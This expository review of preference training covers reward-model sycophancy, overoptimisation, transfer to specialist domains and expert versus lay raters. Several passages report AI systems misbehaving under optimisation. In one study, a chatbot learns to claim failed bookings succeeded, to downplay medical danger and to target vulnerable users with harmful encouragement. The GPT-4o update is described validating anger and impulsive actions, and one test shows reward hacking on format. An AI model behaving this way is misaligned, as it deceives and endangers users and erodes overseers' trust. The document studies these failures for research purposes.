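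To test whether reward models score correct answers above agreeable ones, researchers took factual questions and added a hint of the user's mistaken belief. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. The corrections scored higher on average for most questions, but the agreeing answers scored higher for roughly 30–40%.

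The direction of the gap also predicted whether optimisation increased or reduced sycophancy. The researchers had a fine-tuned model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic where the reward model favoured agreement and less sycophantic where it favoured correction. A version of the model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic overall than the fine-tuned version.

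Raters may favour answers that agree with the user because they find agreement kinder or because they share the user's mistake. Itai Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the problem is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, since that person is judging replies to their own beliefs, but they did not test this. They also derive a correction that subtracts just enough reward from agreeing answers to stop sycophancy from rising during training. It requires a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief, and they have not yet tried it in training.

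Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, checked three public datasets of human comparisons for a preference for agreement. They used an AI grader to judge how far each answer endorsed the user's claims and, separately, whether the claims deserved endorsement. Each margin below is the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

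| Dataset | Who rated | Margin, all claims | Margin, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd workers acting as users | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Arena | Real users of the website | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Raters in five countries, recruited to capture diverse values | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it is justified because users are often right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that it is too broad to say raters teach models to flatter. That seems correct for these datasets as a whole. But in the Arena data, the preference for agreement is large when users make invalid moral claims. Even a weak preference may be harmful, because training can turn it into a strong habit, as it did with bold headings.

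Replacing human raters with AI judges may not solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour agreement. They trained a small Llama model against rubrics that either emphasised or played down each value. Emphasising the values raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points relative to playing them down, a modest effect for values chosen to encourage agreement.

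Some sycophancy also arises after training. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points. How often a chatbot agrees with users is therefore a poor measure of what its raters rewarded.

### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case of sycophancy in a released product is an update to GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished rolling it out on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model not only flattered people but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

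The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial when tested separately, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment isolating the effect of the thumbs ratings. An earlier company statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

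Before launch, the automated evaluations had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model had seemed to like it. None of OpenAI's launch tests evaluated sycophancy. Its expert testers, who talk to each new model, had not specifically flagged sycophancy, but some had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style.

OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision. The testers had noticed a real problem, although they described it partly as a change of style. When a model starts encouraging angry people to act on impulse, its advice has changed, but a tester who sees only a few conversations could easily mistake this for excessive warmth. The users in the trial were even less able to notice, because each saw only their own conversations and many presumably enjoyed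 being agreed with.

### Feedback from users and from paid raters

Developers like thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings because they are free, plentiful and come from the product's users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied what could go wrong if a developer optimised for these ratings directly. (Carroll is also one of the three researchers who re-examined the experiment by Wen and colleagues.) They trained Llama 3 8B on ratings from simulated users, played by other language models, in four kinds of conversation.

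In one, the chatbot tried to book tickets or a table, but the booking system hit an error that the user didn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to claim the booking had succeeded. In another, users were considering something harmful, such as skipping a medicine after an organ transplant, and the chatbot learned to play down the danger. It also learned to endorse extreme political views and to encourage users who wanted to return to drugs. Before this training, the model had behaved well in nearly all these situations, and its behaviour changed within a few rounds.

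In those experiments, every user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic, particularly for conversations about personal problems. So the researchers ran a version in which only 2% of users were susceptible to harmful encouragement, and gave the chatbot a short history of each user with clues to their character. The chatbot learned to identify the 2% and behaved properly with everyone else. In one example, a chef had shouted at his staff and his wife. The chatbot encouraged him to explore the causes of his stress when his history suggested he was independent-minded, but when it suggested he was gullible, the chatbot told him that his staff and family were weak and that he should assert his dominance.

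Such a narrow strategy is hard to detect. The trained models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training improved some test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some cases, but in the booking conversations the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead began talking users out of making them.

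These experiments show that an optimiser can find such strategies when the feedback favours them. They can't show how often real people would give that kind of feedback, because the researchers told the simulated users how to respond. The 2% experiment also depended on the chatbot having clues about which users were vulnerable, though a chatbot that remembers past conversations may well have them.

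A model trained on paid raters' judgments usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn to exploit only weaknesses that many raters share, such as the habit of checking a summary for copied sentences. A model trained on users' ratings may have a lot of information about each user and can learn a different approach for each kind of person.

Paid raters also have less at stake than users. A user who hopes that a sore calf is only a strain may reward the chatbot for saying so, while a rater has no such hope and has instructions to put accuracy first. An employer can also check a rater's work against known answers and stop using someone who performs badly. But some raters partly take on the user's point of view, as the crowd workers behind HH-RLHF did when they judged answers as if they had written the requests themselves.

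Unlike raters, users may eventually find out whether the advice was good, as the patient will when they learn whether there was a clot. But a thumbs-up at the end of the conversation comes too early to reflect that knowledge.

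## Does preference training carry over into a narrow domain?

Preference training carries over only partly into narrow domains. Training on general conversations can improve a model's medical answers, but reward models trained on general preferences often score specialist work inaccurately. Optimizing a policy too strongly against even a fairly accurate reward model can make the policy worse, and this happens sooner when few of the comparisons used to train the reward model are relevant to the domain.

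### Three separate difficulties

Suppose a patient with a rare metabolic disease asks a chatbot how long they can safely go without food before an operation. Perhaps only a few dozen doctors in the country could judge which of two answers is safer. If a developer collected a hundred thousand comparisons from ordinary raters, the reward model would learn which answers sound careful rather than which are safer.

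Preference training on tax rulings is difficult because few comparisons exist. Thousands of lawyers and accountants could judge a ruling, but each comparison means checking a long file against the law of a particular country and year. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) introduces a set of 1,220 legal comparisons, 940 of them for training, whereas OpenAI's raters made 60,000 choices to teach GPT-2 to summarise.

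A textbook proof may avoid both problems, since many mathematicians could judge it and supply comparisons. But a reward model trained on chat has learned from few proofs, and proofs differ from chat answers in ways that may make its scores wrong. A chat answer with one weak sentence is usually still good, so the model may give a high score to a clearly written proof even when one false step makes it invalid.

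Many fields have all three of these problems, and each needs a different solution. A bigger budget buys more comparisons of tax rulings, but it can't quickly produce more specialists in a rare disease, and extra chat comparisons won't train a reward model to detect a false proof.

### When training pushes too hard

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which the policy generates n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Each score is the answer's true quality plus an error. With four answers to a tax question, the winner is usually one of the better ones. With thousands, a few may score far above their true quality, such as a confident answer that cites a ruling that doesn't exist, and one of these may win. As the pool grows, the winner's score keeps rising, but its true quality rises at first, then levels off and can eventually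 fall, a pattern researchers call overoptimisation.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect at OpenAI. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. Smaller reward models learned from its choices, and the researchers watched what happened to the true reward as they optimised against the smaller ones. For best-of-n sampling, the results fitted a simple formula:

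true reward = d(a − bd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with b log d in place of bd.

In a made-up example, a = 1 for two reward models, with b = 0.2 for the better one and b = 0.4 for the worse one.

| Answers to choose from | True reward, better reward model | True reward, worse reward model |
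|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 12 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 1.18 | 0.46 |
| 1,400 | 1.25 | 0.00 |
| 60,000 | 1.16 | −0.84 |

True reward peaks at about 1,400 answers with the better reward model and at about 12 with the worse one. With the worse model, choosing from 1,400 answers is no better than taking one at random.

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons led to higher true reward and less overoptimisation. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

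Random error alone doesn't explain why true quality falls. If quality and error were independent and both followed a bell curve, choosing answers by score would still raise quality, just by less than the score suggests. If errors varied as much as quality, half of any rise in the score would be real. For quality to fall, very large errors must be more common than a bell curve allows, or optimisation must reach answers whose reward-model scores are systematically wrong.

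DPO is also prone to overoptimisation, even though it uses no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve describing overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fitted DPO-type methods, with GPT-4's preferences standing in for true reward. Correcting for length did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

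The 2022 study found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an upper limit:

gain in true reward ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

In this formula, σ is the spread of true quality among possible answers, K is how far the policy may diverge from the reference model, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons give no information about other answers, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM. The square root and logarithm appear in the formula because the best of N draws from a bell curve lies at most σ√(2 log N) above the average.

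The limit rises very slowly with more data. If every comparison is relevant, 940 comparisons allow a gain of up to 3.9σ and 60,000 allow up to 4.8σ. But if only 1% of the answers in the larger set are relevant to a tax question, the limit for that set falls to 3.8σ, slightly below the limit for 940 comparisons that are all about tax. Aouad and colleagues treat p as a simplification, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they suggest that a small specialist dataset can be as useful as a much larger general one.

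The formula also suggests stopping training once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), because diverging further from the reference model can't raise the limit and in practice risks letting the policy exploit the reward model's errors. A developer with a smaller amount of relevant data should therefore keep the policy closer to the reference model.

To test the rule, the researchers had a 70-billion-parameter reward model make between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then trained smaller reward models on them. The peak in true reward grew roughly as the rule predicts, even with about a third of the choices reversed at random. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well. The prompts were general and a model again replaced human judges, so nobody has yet confirmed the rule with experts in a specialist field.

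### When the preferences change

Comparisons collected elsewhere are less useful if they reflect different preferences. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured this loss of usefulness with six public datasets, three on helpfulness (Anthropic Helpful, HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback) and three on harmlessness (Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL).

The study also tested weak supervision, in which a weaker judge labels training data for a stronger model. The researchers trained a small model on the original labels for half of a dataset, then used it to label the other half for a model with 8 billion parameters. They compared this larger model with one of the same size trained on the original labels of whichever dataset they were testing.

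| Average shortfall in accuracy | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| On the dataset used for training | 1.01 |
| On other datasets in the same category | 6.37 |
| Part that remains with the original training labels | 5.22 |
| Part due to weak supervision | 1.15 |

So about four-fifths of the shortfall on other datasets came from the change of dataset. In one case that was much worse than average, a Llama model trained on HelpSteer3's original labels predicted 79.3% of HelpSteer3's preferences but only 61.0% of Anthropic Helpful's. Training on Anthropic Helpful itself gave 72.6%, and guessing would give 50%.

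Weak judges may still be a serious problem. The small models were at most about five points less accurate than the large ones when both learned from original labels, and a lay rater may be much further behind a tax lawyer. The datasets also differ in more than their prompts. Preferred answers average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful, and UltraFeedback's preferences come from GPT-4. Part of the shortfall may therefore reflect disagreement about what makes a good answer. All six datasets are general, so the loss could be larger or smaller in law or medicine.

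Le and colleagues reduced the shortfall on other datasets to 5.45 points by penalising changes to the larger model's internal representations. This removed most of the shortfall caused by weak supervision but left the one caused by changing datasets.

A mismatch can also spoil policy training. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) ran PPO on a fine-tuned Tülu 3 8B with 17 different reward models. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, provided they had the same origins as the policy and were trained on similar prompts. When either condition failed, results dropped sharply, and some of the highest-scoring reward models barely helped. A developer therefore can't assume that the best general reward model will work.

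Harmful preferences can spread easily from one field to another. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), a reward model trained on 1,000 medical pairs preferred the harmful answer in 99% of medical test pairs, 97% of legal ones and 83% of financial ones. Before training, the underlying language model had favoured the harmful answer in about a quarter of all pairs. The 2022 threshold of 2,000 comparisons is therefore probably out of date, at least when the preference is simple and the model is already capable.

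### Accuracy by field

Most benchmarks for reward models divide questions by skill, not by profession. In RewardBench 2, which *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) still uses, most questions have one good answer and three bad ones, so guessing scores 25%. The top model in the 2025 RewardBench 2 paper, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 98% on staying on topic and 97% on safety. It scored lower on tasks where a judge has to check details, with 85% on factual accuracy, 78% on mathematics and 66% on precise instructions, such as avoiding a particular letter.

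*LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) breaks down results within one profession. It tested judges on 1,331 pairs of answers to questions about Chinese law, where guessing scores 50%. The judges included purpose-built reward models and general chatbots instructed to compare the answers.

| Judge | Legal knowledge | Understanding documents | Analysis | Decisions | Drafting | Overall |
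|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 92% | 81% | 87% | 88% | 83% | 87% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 79% | 88% | 73% | 82% | 84% |
| Skywork V2, built on Qwen3 8B | 77% | 71% | 84% | 80% | 73% | 78% |
| Skywork V2, built on Llama 3.1 8B | 68% | 65% | 76% | 75% | 64% | 71% |

The last row shows the model that led RewardBench 2. On law, it scored well below its Qwen-based relative, which had scored about six points lower on RewardBench 2. Language probably explains some of this, since the legal questions are in Chinese. All these scores may also be inflated, because the researchers removed contested cases by keeping only pairs on which a human annotator agreed with the automatic scoring.

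The differences matter when a judge has to choose an answer. A small Qwen model scored 51.0 on samples from two other legal benchmarks. The score rose to 54.3 when the model wrote four answers to each question and Claude Opus 4.5 picked one, but only to 51.3 when the Llama-based Skywork model picked.

More legal comparisons did not reliably help, so their number was evidently not the main limit. Huang and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to label about 39,000 legal pairs and trained a standard reward model on them, starting from Qwen3 8B. It scored 73.0%, below the 75.7% Qwen3 8B scored with instructions alone. A version that wrote out its judgements scored 79.0%. With the older Qwen2.5 7B, training a standard reward model raised accuracy from 65.8% to 72.6%, but training on a subset of 6,000 pairs worked equally well.

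A single figure for a profession can also hide large differences within it. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,804 comparisons by more than 700 clinicians, who also rated chatbots' answers for harm and accuracy. The share of answers that failed on harm, accuracy or both was 38.2% in pathology, 89.9% for electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), and almost zero in general surgery and endocrinology.

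Ranking 12 chatbots by the clinicians' preferences also gave almost no indication of how often clinicians rated each chatbot's answers harmful. They rated the most preferred chatbot's answers harmful 18.0% of the time, compared with 6.8% for one near the bottom of the ranking. The comparison is rough because the chatbots did not all face the same cases, but it suggests that a reward model could predict these experts' choices well and still not learn which answers are safe.

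### When the policy moves to another field

A policy can improve in a field even if its reward model judges that field imperfectly. What improves depends partly on what the preference data covered. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) trained four models with up to 7 billion parameters on Anthropic's general HH-RLHF data, using supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers and then PPO or DPO.

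| Behaviour | Change from the pretrained model | Stage mainly responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to recognise an immoral act | Fell from 57% to 38% (PPO) or 40% (DPO) | Both |
| Agreeing with stereotypes | Rose from under 40% to over 80% | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Choosing the true answer to trick questions | Fell by a quarter | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Revealing private information | Rose by 12% | PPO or DPO |
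| Writing toxic text | Little change | Neither |

Moral judgement, the property closest to the dataset's subject, improved at both stages. Li and colleagues suspect that the models agreed with stereotypes more because they became more willing to agree with users in general. The models are old and small, and preference training does not always reduce truthfulness. In experiments by Geng and colleagues, DPO with different data made Tülu 3 8B more truthful.

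Newer experiments have found gains in specialist fields. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) trained three small Qwen models on general prompts, and all three improved on HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 health conversations with marking criteria written by doctors. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) started from medical tasks instead. After training, a 27-billion-parameter model improved by 7.4 points out of 100 on hard finance questions and by 5.6 on legal ones. Habits such as answering every part of a question probably help in most professions. AI models produced the rewards in both experiments, so the results show that skills can carry over, but not that training on human preferences would have the same effect.

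Preference training is less effective at supplying missing knowledge. In *MedLLM* (2026), DPO on medical questions made a very small model favour right answers over wrong ones by a much wider margin, but its accuracy hardly changed. The training mostly increased the model's confidence in distinctions it could already make.

A shortage of expert comparisons can also lead developers to reward style by accident. *Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (2026) examines models that answer questions about medical images. To save money, developers often label a reference answer as preferred and the model's own answer as rejected. Reference answers tend to be shorter, so DPO trained the model to match their length but did not make it more accurate. The model got better at distinguishing preferred answers from rejected ones, which a developer could easily mistake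 for an improvement in medical accuracy.

### Checkable and uncheckable answers

A narrow domain is easier when its answers can be checked, because a judge can then rely less on expertise. How easily they can be checked varies even within law. In the legal benchmark, Huang and colleagues gave five AI judges a reference answer for each question. This improved their accuracy by an average of 9.4 points on decisions, such as predicting a sentence, but by only 0.6 points on drafting documents such as indictments. Drafts are harder to check against a reference because two good indictments may look quite different, whereas a court's sentence is a matter of record.

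Checkable answers are useful only if the reward depends on whether they are correct. In a test in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model answered questions about charts but was rewarded only for format. Its reward rose to 4.7 times its initial value, while its accuracy rose to only 1.1 times its initial value.

Medicine has both kinds of answer, often in the same conversation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) uses simulated consultations in which a program can score the cost of asking for more information and the value of the final action. It notes that communication, expressing uncertainty, and trade-offs that depend on the patient's preferences may still require human judgement. For the patient with the rare disease, a program could compare the recommended fasting time with a guideline, if one exists. A specialist would still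 have to decide whether to delay the operation if the guideline didn't fit the patient.

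## What do non-expert raters miss?

Non-expert raters tend to miss problems in what an answer claims or advises, especially when it sounds kind or professional. They also sometimes prefer writing that experts dislike. But experts sometimes agree with them. In one study, licensed therapists preferred chatbots' answers to those of other therapists, just as ordinary users did.

An expert and a non-expert can disagree about an answer for several reasons. A rater who prefers the answer telling the patient with calf pain to rest and stretch may not know that the pain could come from a clot. Or the rater may know this but value reassurance more than a doctor would. Or the rater may have had one minute and would have spotted the problem in ten. An experimenter could separate these explanations by telling some raters about the clot and giving others more time.

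None of the main comparisons of experts and laypeople did both. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the raters whom RLHF misled all had the same time limit for each task, so the study can't show how much extra time would have helped. The comparisons also measured only how people judged finished outputs. Nobody trained a model on the ratings, so any effect on a trained model is an inference.

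### Comforting people and agreeing with them

*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) compares expert and lay judgements of emotional support. It distinguishes three things a supportive reply can do. If someone writes, "My sister left me out of her party to humiliate me," a reply can soothe ("That must have hurt"), reframe ("Could she have thought you were away?") or endorse ("She wanted to humiliate you"). Endorsing means agreeing with the person's explanation or moral judgement, or heightening the emotion.

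All three replies can have the same warm tone, but they are likely to have different results. The writer might send the sister an angry message after the endorsing reply, but call her and ask about it after the reframing one. The endorsing reply also makes a claim about the sister's motives that the other two don't. A model that regularly endorses therefore has a different strategy from one that regularly reframes, even if they sound alike.

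The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna reply to 2,991 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice. It answered each post once with no assigned role, once as a close friend, and once as a licensed therapist. Two AI judges scored the replies. Two clinically trained annotators also coded 60 of them, and 94 lay raters, all American adults, judged the same 60 plus 30 more, with about three raters per reply. The lay raters used an adapted version of the experts' checklist, so they knew what to look for.

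| Behaviour | Friend, compared with no role | Therapist, compared with no role | Lay raters marked it when both experts did | Lay raters left it unmarked when both experts did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | +0.35 | +0.48 | 86% | 59% |
| Reframing | −0.08 | +0.22 | 67% | 80% |
| Endorsing | +0.21 | −0.10 | 60% | 86% |

Both roles made the replies more soothing, but replies in the friend role endorsed more and those in the therapist role reframed more. The changes are given in standard deviations, which measure how much the replies typically vary. The lay raters' results are majority votes.

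Lay raters caught 18 of the 30 cases of endorsing that both experts marked. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. Lay raters seldom saw endorsing where the experts agreed there was none, but they often saw soothing where there was none. Averaging the last two columns gives about 73% for all three behaviours. By this measure, lay raters could recognise endorsing about as well as soothing, but they were more reluctant to mark it. Perhaps some noticed the agreement and took it for ordinary kindness.

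The raters did notice differences in manner. They identified the role behind a reply 48% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, mainly because they recognised the therapist. Yet they rated the roles about equally helpful, with average scores of 2.87 out of 4 for the friend, 2.78 for the therapist and 2.73 for no role.

Chi and colleagues see this as a blind spot in preference-based evaluations. If raters' comparisons followed these scores, a reward model would learn almost nothing about whether to endorse or reframe. Training would then do little to discourage endorsing, though it would not necessarily increase it.

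Raters may still mind when a reply endorses the user's explanation, even though the friend and the therapist scored similarly. Across the full set of posts, the friend endorsed the user's explanation only 13 percentage points more often than the therapist did. If that was also true of the replies the lay raters saw, and they took off half a point for each endorsement, the friend's average would drop by less than 0.07 points, which the study was too small to detect. The study therefore gives stronger evidence that people fail to notice endorsement than that they don't mind it. It did not vary how much time raters had, so it can't show whether they missed endorsement because they were rushed.

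The experts are also an imperfect standard. They agreed with each other only moderately about endorsing, and they did not rate helpfulness. Endorsing is not always a mistake either, since someone whose sister really is cruel may need to hear that she is.

Crowd workers also did poorly in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), matching experts less closely than AI judges did wherever the experts agreed substantially with one another. But Bavaresco and colleagues tested 11 models on 20 language tasks in 2025 and found that the models' judgments were closer to those of non-experts than to those of experts, according to *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026).

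### Five physicians and ten laypeople

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated three chatbots' answers to each of 30 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. The raters did not know which chatbot wrote each answer. Scores below are averages on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Quality | Rated by | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini Pro 2.5 |
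|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical accuracy | Physicians | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Completeness | Physicians | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Potential harm (lower is better) | Physicians | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Trustworthiness | Laypeople | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Clear steps to take | Laypeople | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
| Ease of understanding | Laypeople | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

Physicians saw a clear difference in accuracy between the best and worst chatbots, 0.54 points, while laypeople trusted them almost equally, with a gap of 0.15. But laypeople clearly separated the chatbots on whether the answer gave them steps to take, and ranked them in the same order as the physicians did on accuracy. The researchers' description of the lay ratings as showing little separation between the models therefore fits the trust ratings but not these.

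The order was reversed for ease of understanding. Even among ChatGPT's answers, those that physicians rated as more accurate and complete tended to be harder for laypeople to understand. If each layperson had picked the best answer, the result would have depended on how much they valued clear steps relative to easy reading. Laypeople who preferred the easiest answer would have favoured the chatbot that physicians rated least accurate.

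The study can't show that laypeople missed medical errors, because they weren't asked about accuracy. The physicians also weren't asked about trust. The study was very small, the laypeople were about 25 years old on average, and most of the physicians were residents, still training in a specialty. Claude's answers were limited to 300 tokens, which may have lowered its completeness score.

### When readers want something different

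Non-experts may also value different things than experts do. *Communication Styles and Reader Preferences of LLM- and Human-authored COVID-19 Information Explanations* (Zhou, Venkatachalam and colleagues, 2025) compared professional fact-checkers' articles on whether claims about the pandemic were true with articles on the same claims by GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral. The models' articles used less evidence, expressed less certainty and appealed less to shared values, as measured by criteria from research on health communication.

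Then 99 people each read five pairs of articles of similar length, without knowing that AI had written any of them. They preferred the model's article in about 62% of the 495 comparisons, whether asked which was clearer, which gave the necessary information or which was more persuasive. Readers said they liked the models' focus, calm tone and professional manner.

Software, rather than experts, scored these articles on the expert criteria, and its scores may not match a fact-checker's. For example, it scored the models' articles as harder to read, while readers found them clearer. Within each pair of articles, the difference in measured evidence had no significant effect on which one readers found more persuasive. So readers may value evidence less than health communicators do, or the software may measure it badly.

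Readers may also have missed errors. The models sometimes cited sources wrongly or invented them, and Jiawei Zhou and colleagues think these citations still made the articles seem more professional. But they did not check the articles' accuracy, so they can't say how often this happened. Reading time may also have mattered, because the study accepted anyone who spent more than five minutes on five pairs. A participant who took only five minutes would have read nearly 700 words a minute, almost three times normal speed.

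Creative writing offers a clearer example of experts and laypeople having opposite preferences, because both groups answered the same question. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) had 28 readers with master's-level training in creative writing and 516 other college-educated readers compare human and AI writing. When the AI models worked from prompts alone, the trained readers strongly preferred the quality of the human writing (odds ratio almost 8), while the general readers preferred that of the AI writing (odds ratio 1.8).

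This looks more like a difference in taste than a failure to spot errors, although training may also teach people to notice clichés that others overlook. The general readers hardly agreed with one another, so they had no shared standard that a reward model could learn. Training a model on their pooled choices would still move it away from what the trained readers liked, because those choices slightly favored AI writing overall. Prose quality is largely a matter of style, so this result provides less evidence about strategy than the one on emotional support.

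### When experts side with ordinary users

Wang, Keedy and colleagues' *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) found that expertise did not reverse the preference. The researchers took 90 questions from a website where licensed therapists answer the public, and paired a therapist's answer to each question with one from ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama. Without mentioning AI, they asked 150 ordinary users and 23 licensed therapists to rate the answers.

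Both groups rated the chatbots higher for clarity, supportiveness, respect and answering the question, and liked their answers more overall. The therapists also rated the chatbots' answers as more professionally acceptable. The evidence from the therapists is weaker because there were few of them. All 18 of their comparisons favoured the chatbots, but only three remain statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of tests.

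The therapists may have been right. The human answers were shorter than the chatbots' and came from a public message board, where a therapist may write a few quick lines. These answers probably don't represent what the same therapists would say to their own patients.

The therapists may also have been responding to style. Most of the questions were about how an answer came across, and one asked whether it was "respectful, accepting, and not judging". A reply that endorses a patient's unfounded suspicion could score well on that question. Rating professional acceptability comes closer to judging the advice, but the question is broad, and a therapist may not check whether a reply endorses such a suspicion unless asked to.

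Although the chatbots' answers won approval, most users and therapists had reservations about chatbots as a source of help. About three-quarters of users said they would rather see a human therapist. Only about a quarter of the therapists would recommend a chatbot even for general information, and 70% said they were extremely unlikely to recommend one for the kind of advice given in therapy. A developer who collected only ratings of answers would miss these reservations.

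Experts can also miss errors, even when a model is answering questions about papers they wrote. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), ten scientists judged such answers. They readily noticed wrong or incomplete answers, but a list of 20 common kinds of error appeared to help them find problems they had overlooked, particularly subtle fabrications and faulty citations.

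Expertise still helped in identifying what was wrong with an answer. In an earlier stage of the project, an expert and a model developer examined an answer about how engineers had tested an array of microphones before using it. Both noticed that important information was missing, but only the expert saw that the answer had confused the order of events. This single example shows how a non-expert can sense that an answer is weak without identifying the error.

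### The precedent in machine translation

Researchers in machine translation faced this problem before RLHF became common. In 2018, Hassan and colleagues announced that their system had matched human translators on Chinese news, as judged by bilingual crowd workers. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) repeated the evaluation with professional translators and bilingual non-experts. Crowd workers still made about two-thirds of the judgements in the field's main annual competition in 2019, according to *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020).

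Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, had crowd workers and professional translators score the same translations from the 2020 competition on the same scale from 0 to 6, so a difference in method can't explain why the two groups disagreed. These are some of the results for Chinese to English, which covered ten sets of translations, two of them by people.

| Translation | Professionals' score and rank | Crowd workers' score and rank |
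|---|---|---|
| Human A | 4.34 (1st) | 5.09 (2nd) |
| Human B | 4.29 (2nd) | 5.03 (7th) |
| VolcTrans | 4.03 (3rd) | 5.04 (5th) |
| THUNLP | 3.98 (7th) | 5.11 (1st) |
| Online-B | 3.89 (10th) | 4.83 (10th) |

The professionals rated both human translations well above every machine translation. The crowd workers gave higher scores overall, ranked a machine first and placed one of the human translations seventh. But both groups ranked the same machine last, which suggests that crowd workers could recognise the weakest system even though they could not reliably rank the good ones. Some of the crowd ranking may be due to chance, because the crowd scores for different systems were close and each sentence had one crowd rating but three professional ratings.

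For English-to-German translation, professionals and crowd workers both ranked the two ordinary human translations first and second. Linguists made a third by rewording an existing translation as much as possible. Professionals ranked it above every machine translation, but crowd workers ranked it fifth. Freitag and colleagues think crowd workers favour literal translations because they are easier to rate. Similarly, OpenAI's raters preferred summaries with copied sentences, which they could easily check against the article.

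Editing can reveal more than rating because people can fix the errors they notice and care about. In an earlier project covering 11 languages, crowd workers scored machine translations higher than professionals did and made very few corrections. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) reports two explanations from that project's researchers. Crowd workers may not notice subtle differences, and when a translation is hard to improve, they may accept it to avoid the work. More knowledge would help them notice errors, and more time or pay might make them more willing to edit.

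Freitag and colleagues also had a separate group of professionals mark every error and its severity. Their marks ranked the translations much as the other professionals' overall scores had, but showed a wider gap between human and machine translations. A minor error usually counted as one point and a major one as five. For English to German, the two ordinary human translations averaged less than one point per segment (roughly a sentence), and the best machine translation averaged about two. Many automatic scoring programs agreed better with these professionals than the competition's own human raters did.

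Gehrmann (2025) applies this lesson to reward models in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*. He argues that developers should ask whether their raters know enough, because reward models already outperform non-expert raters in many cases and only the best human judgements can improve them further. The translation results support his concern about raters, but they come from ranking finished systems, so they don't show how much training on the crowd workers' scores would harm a policy.

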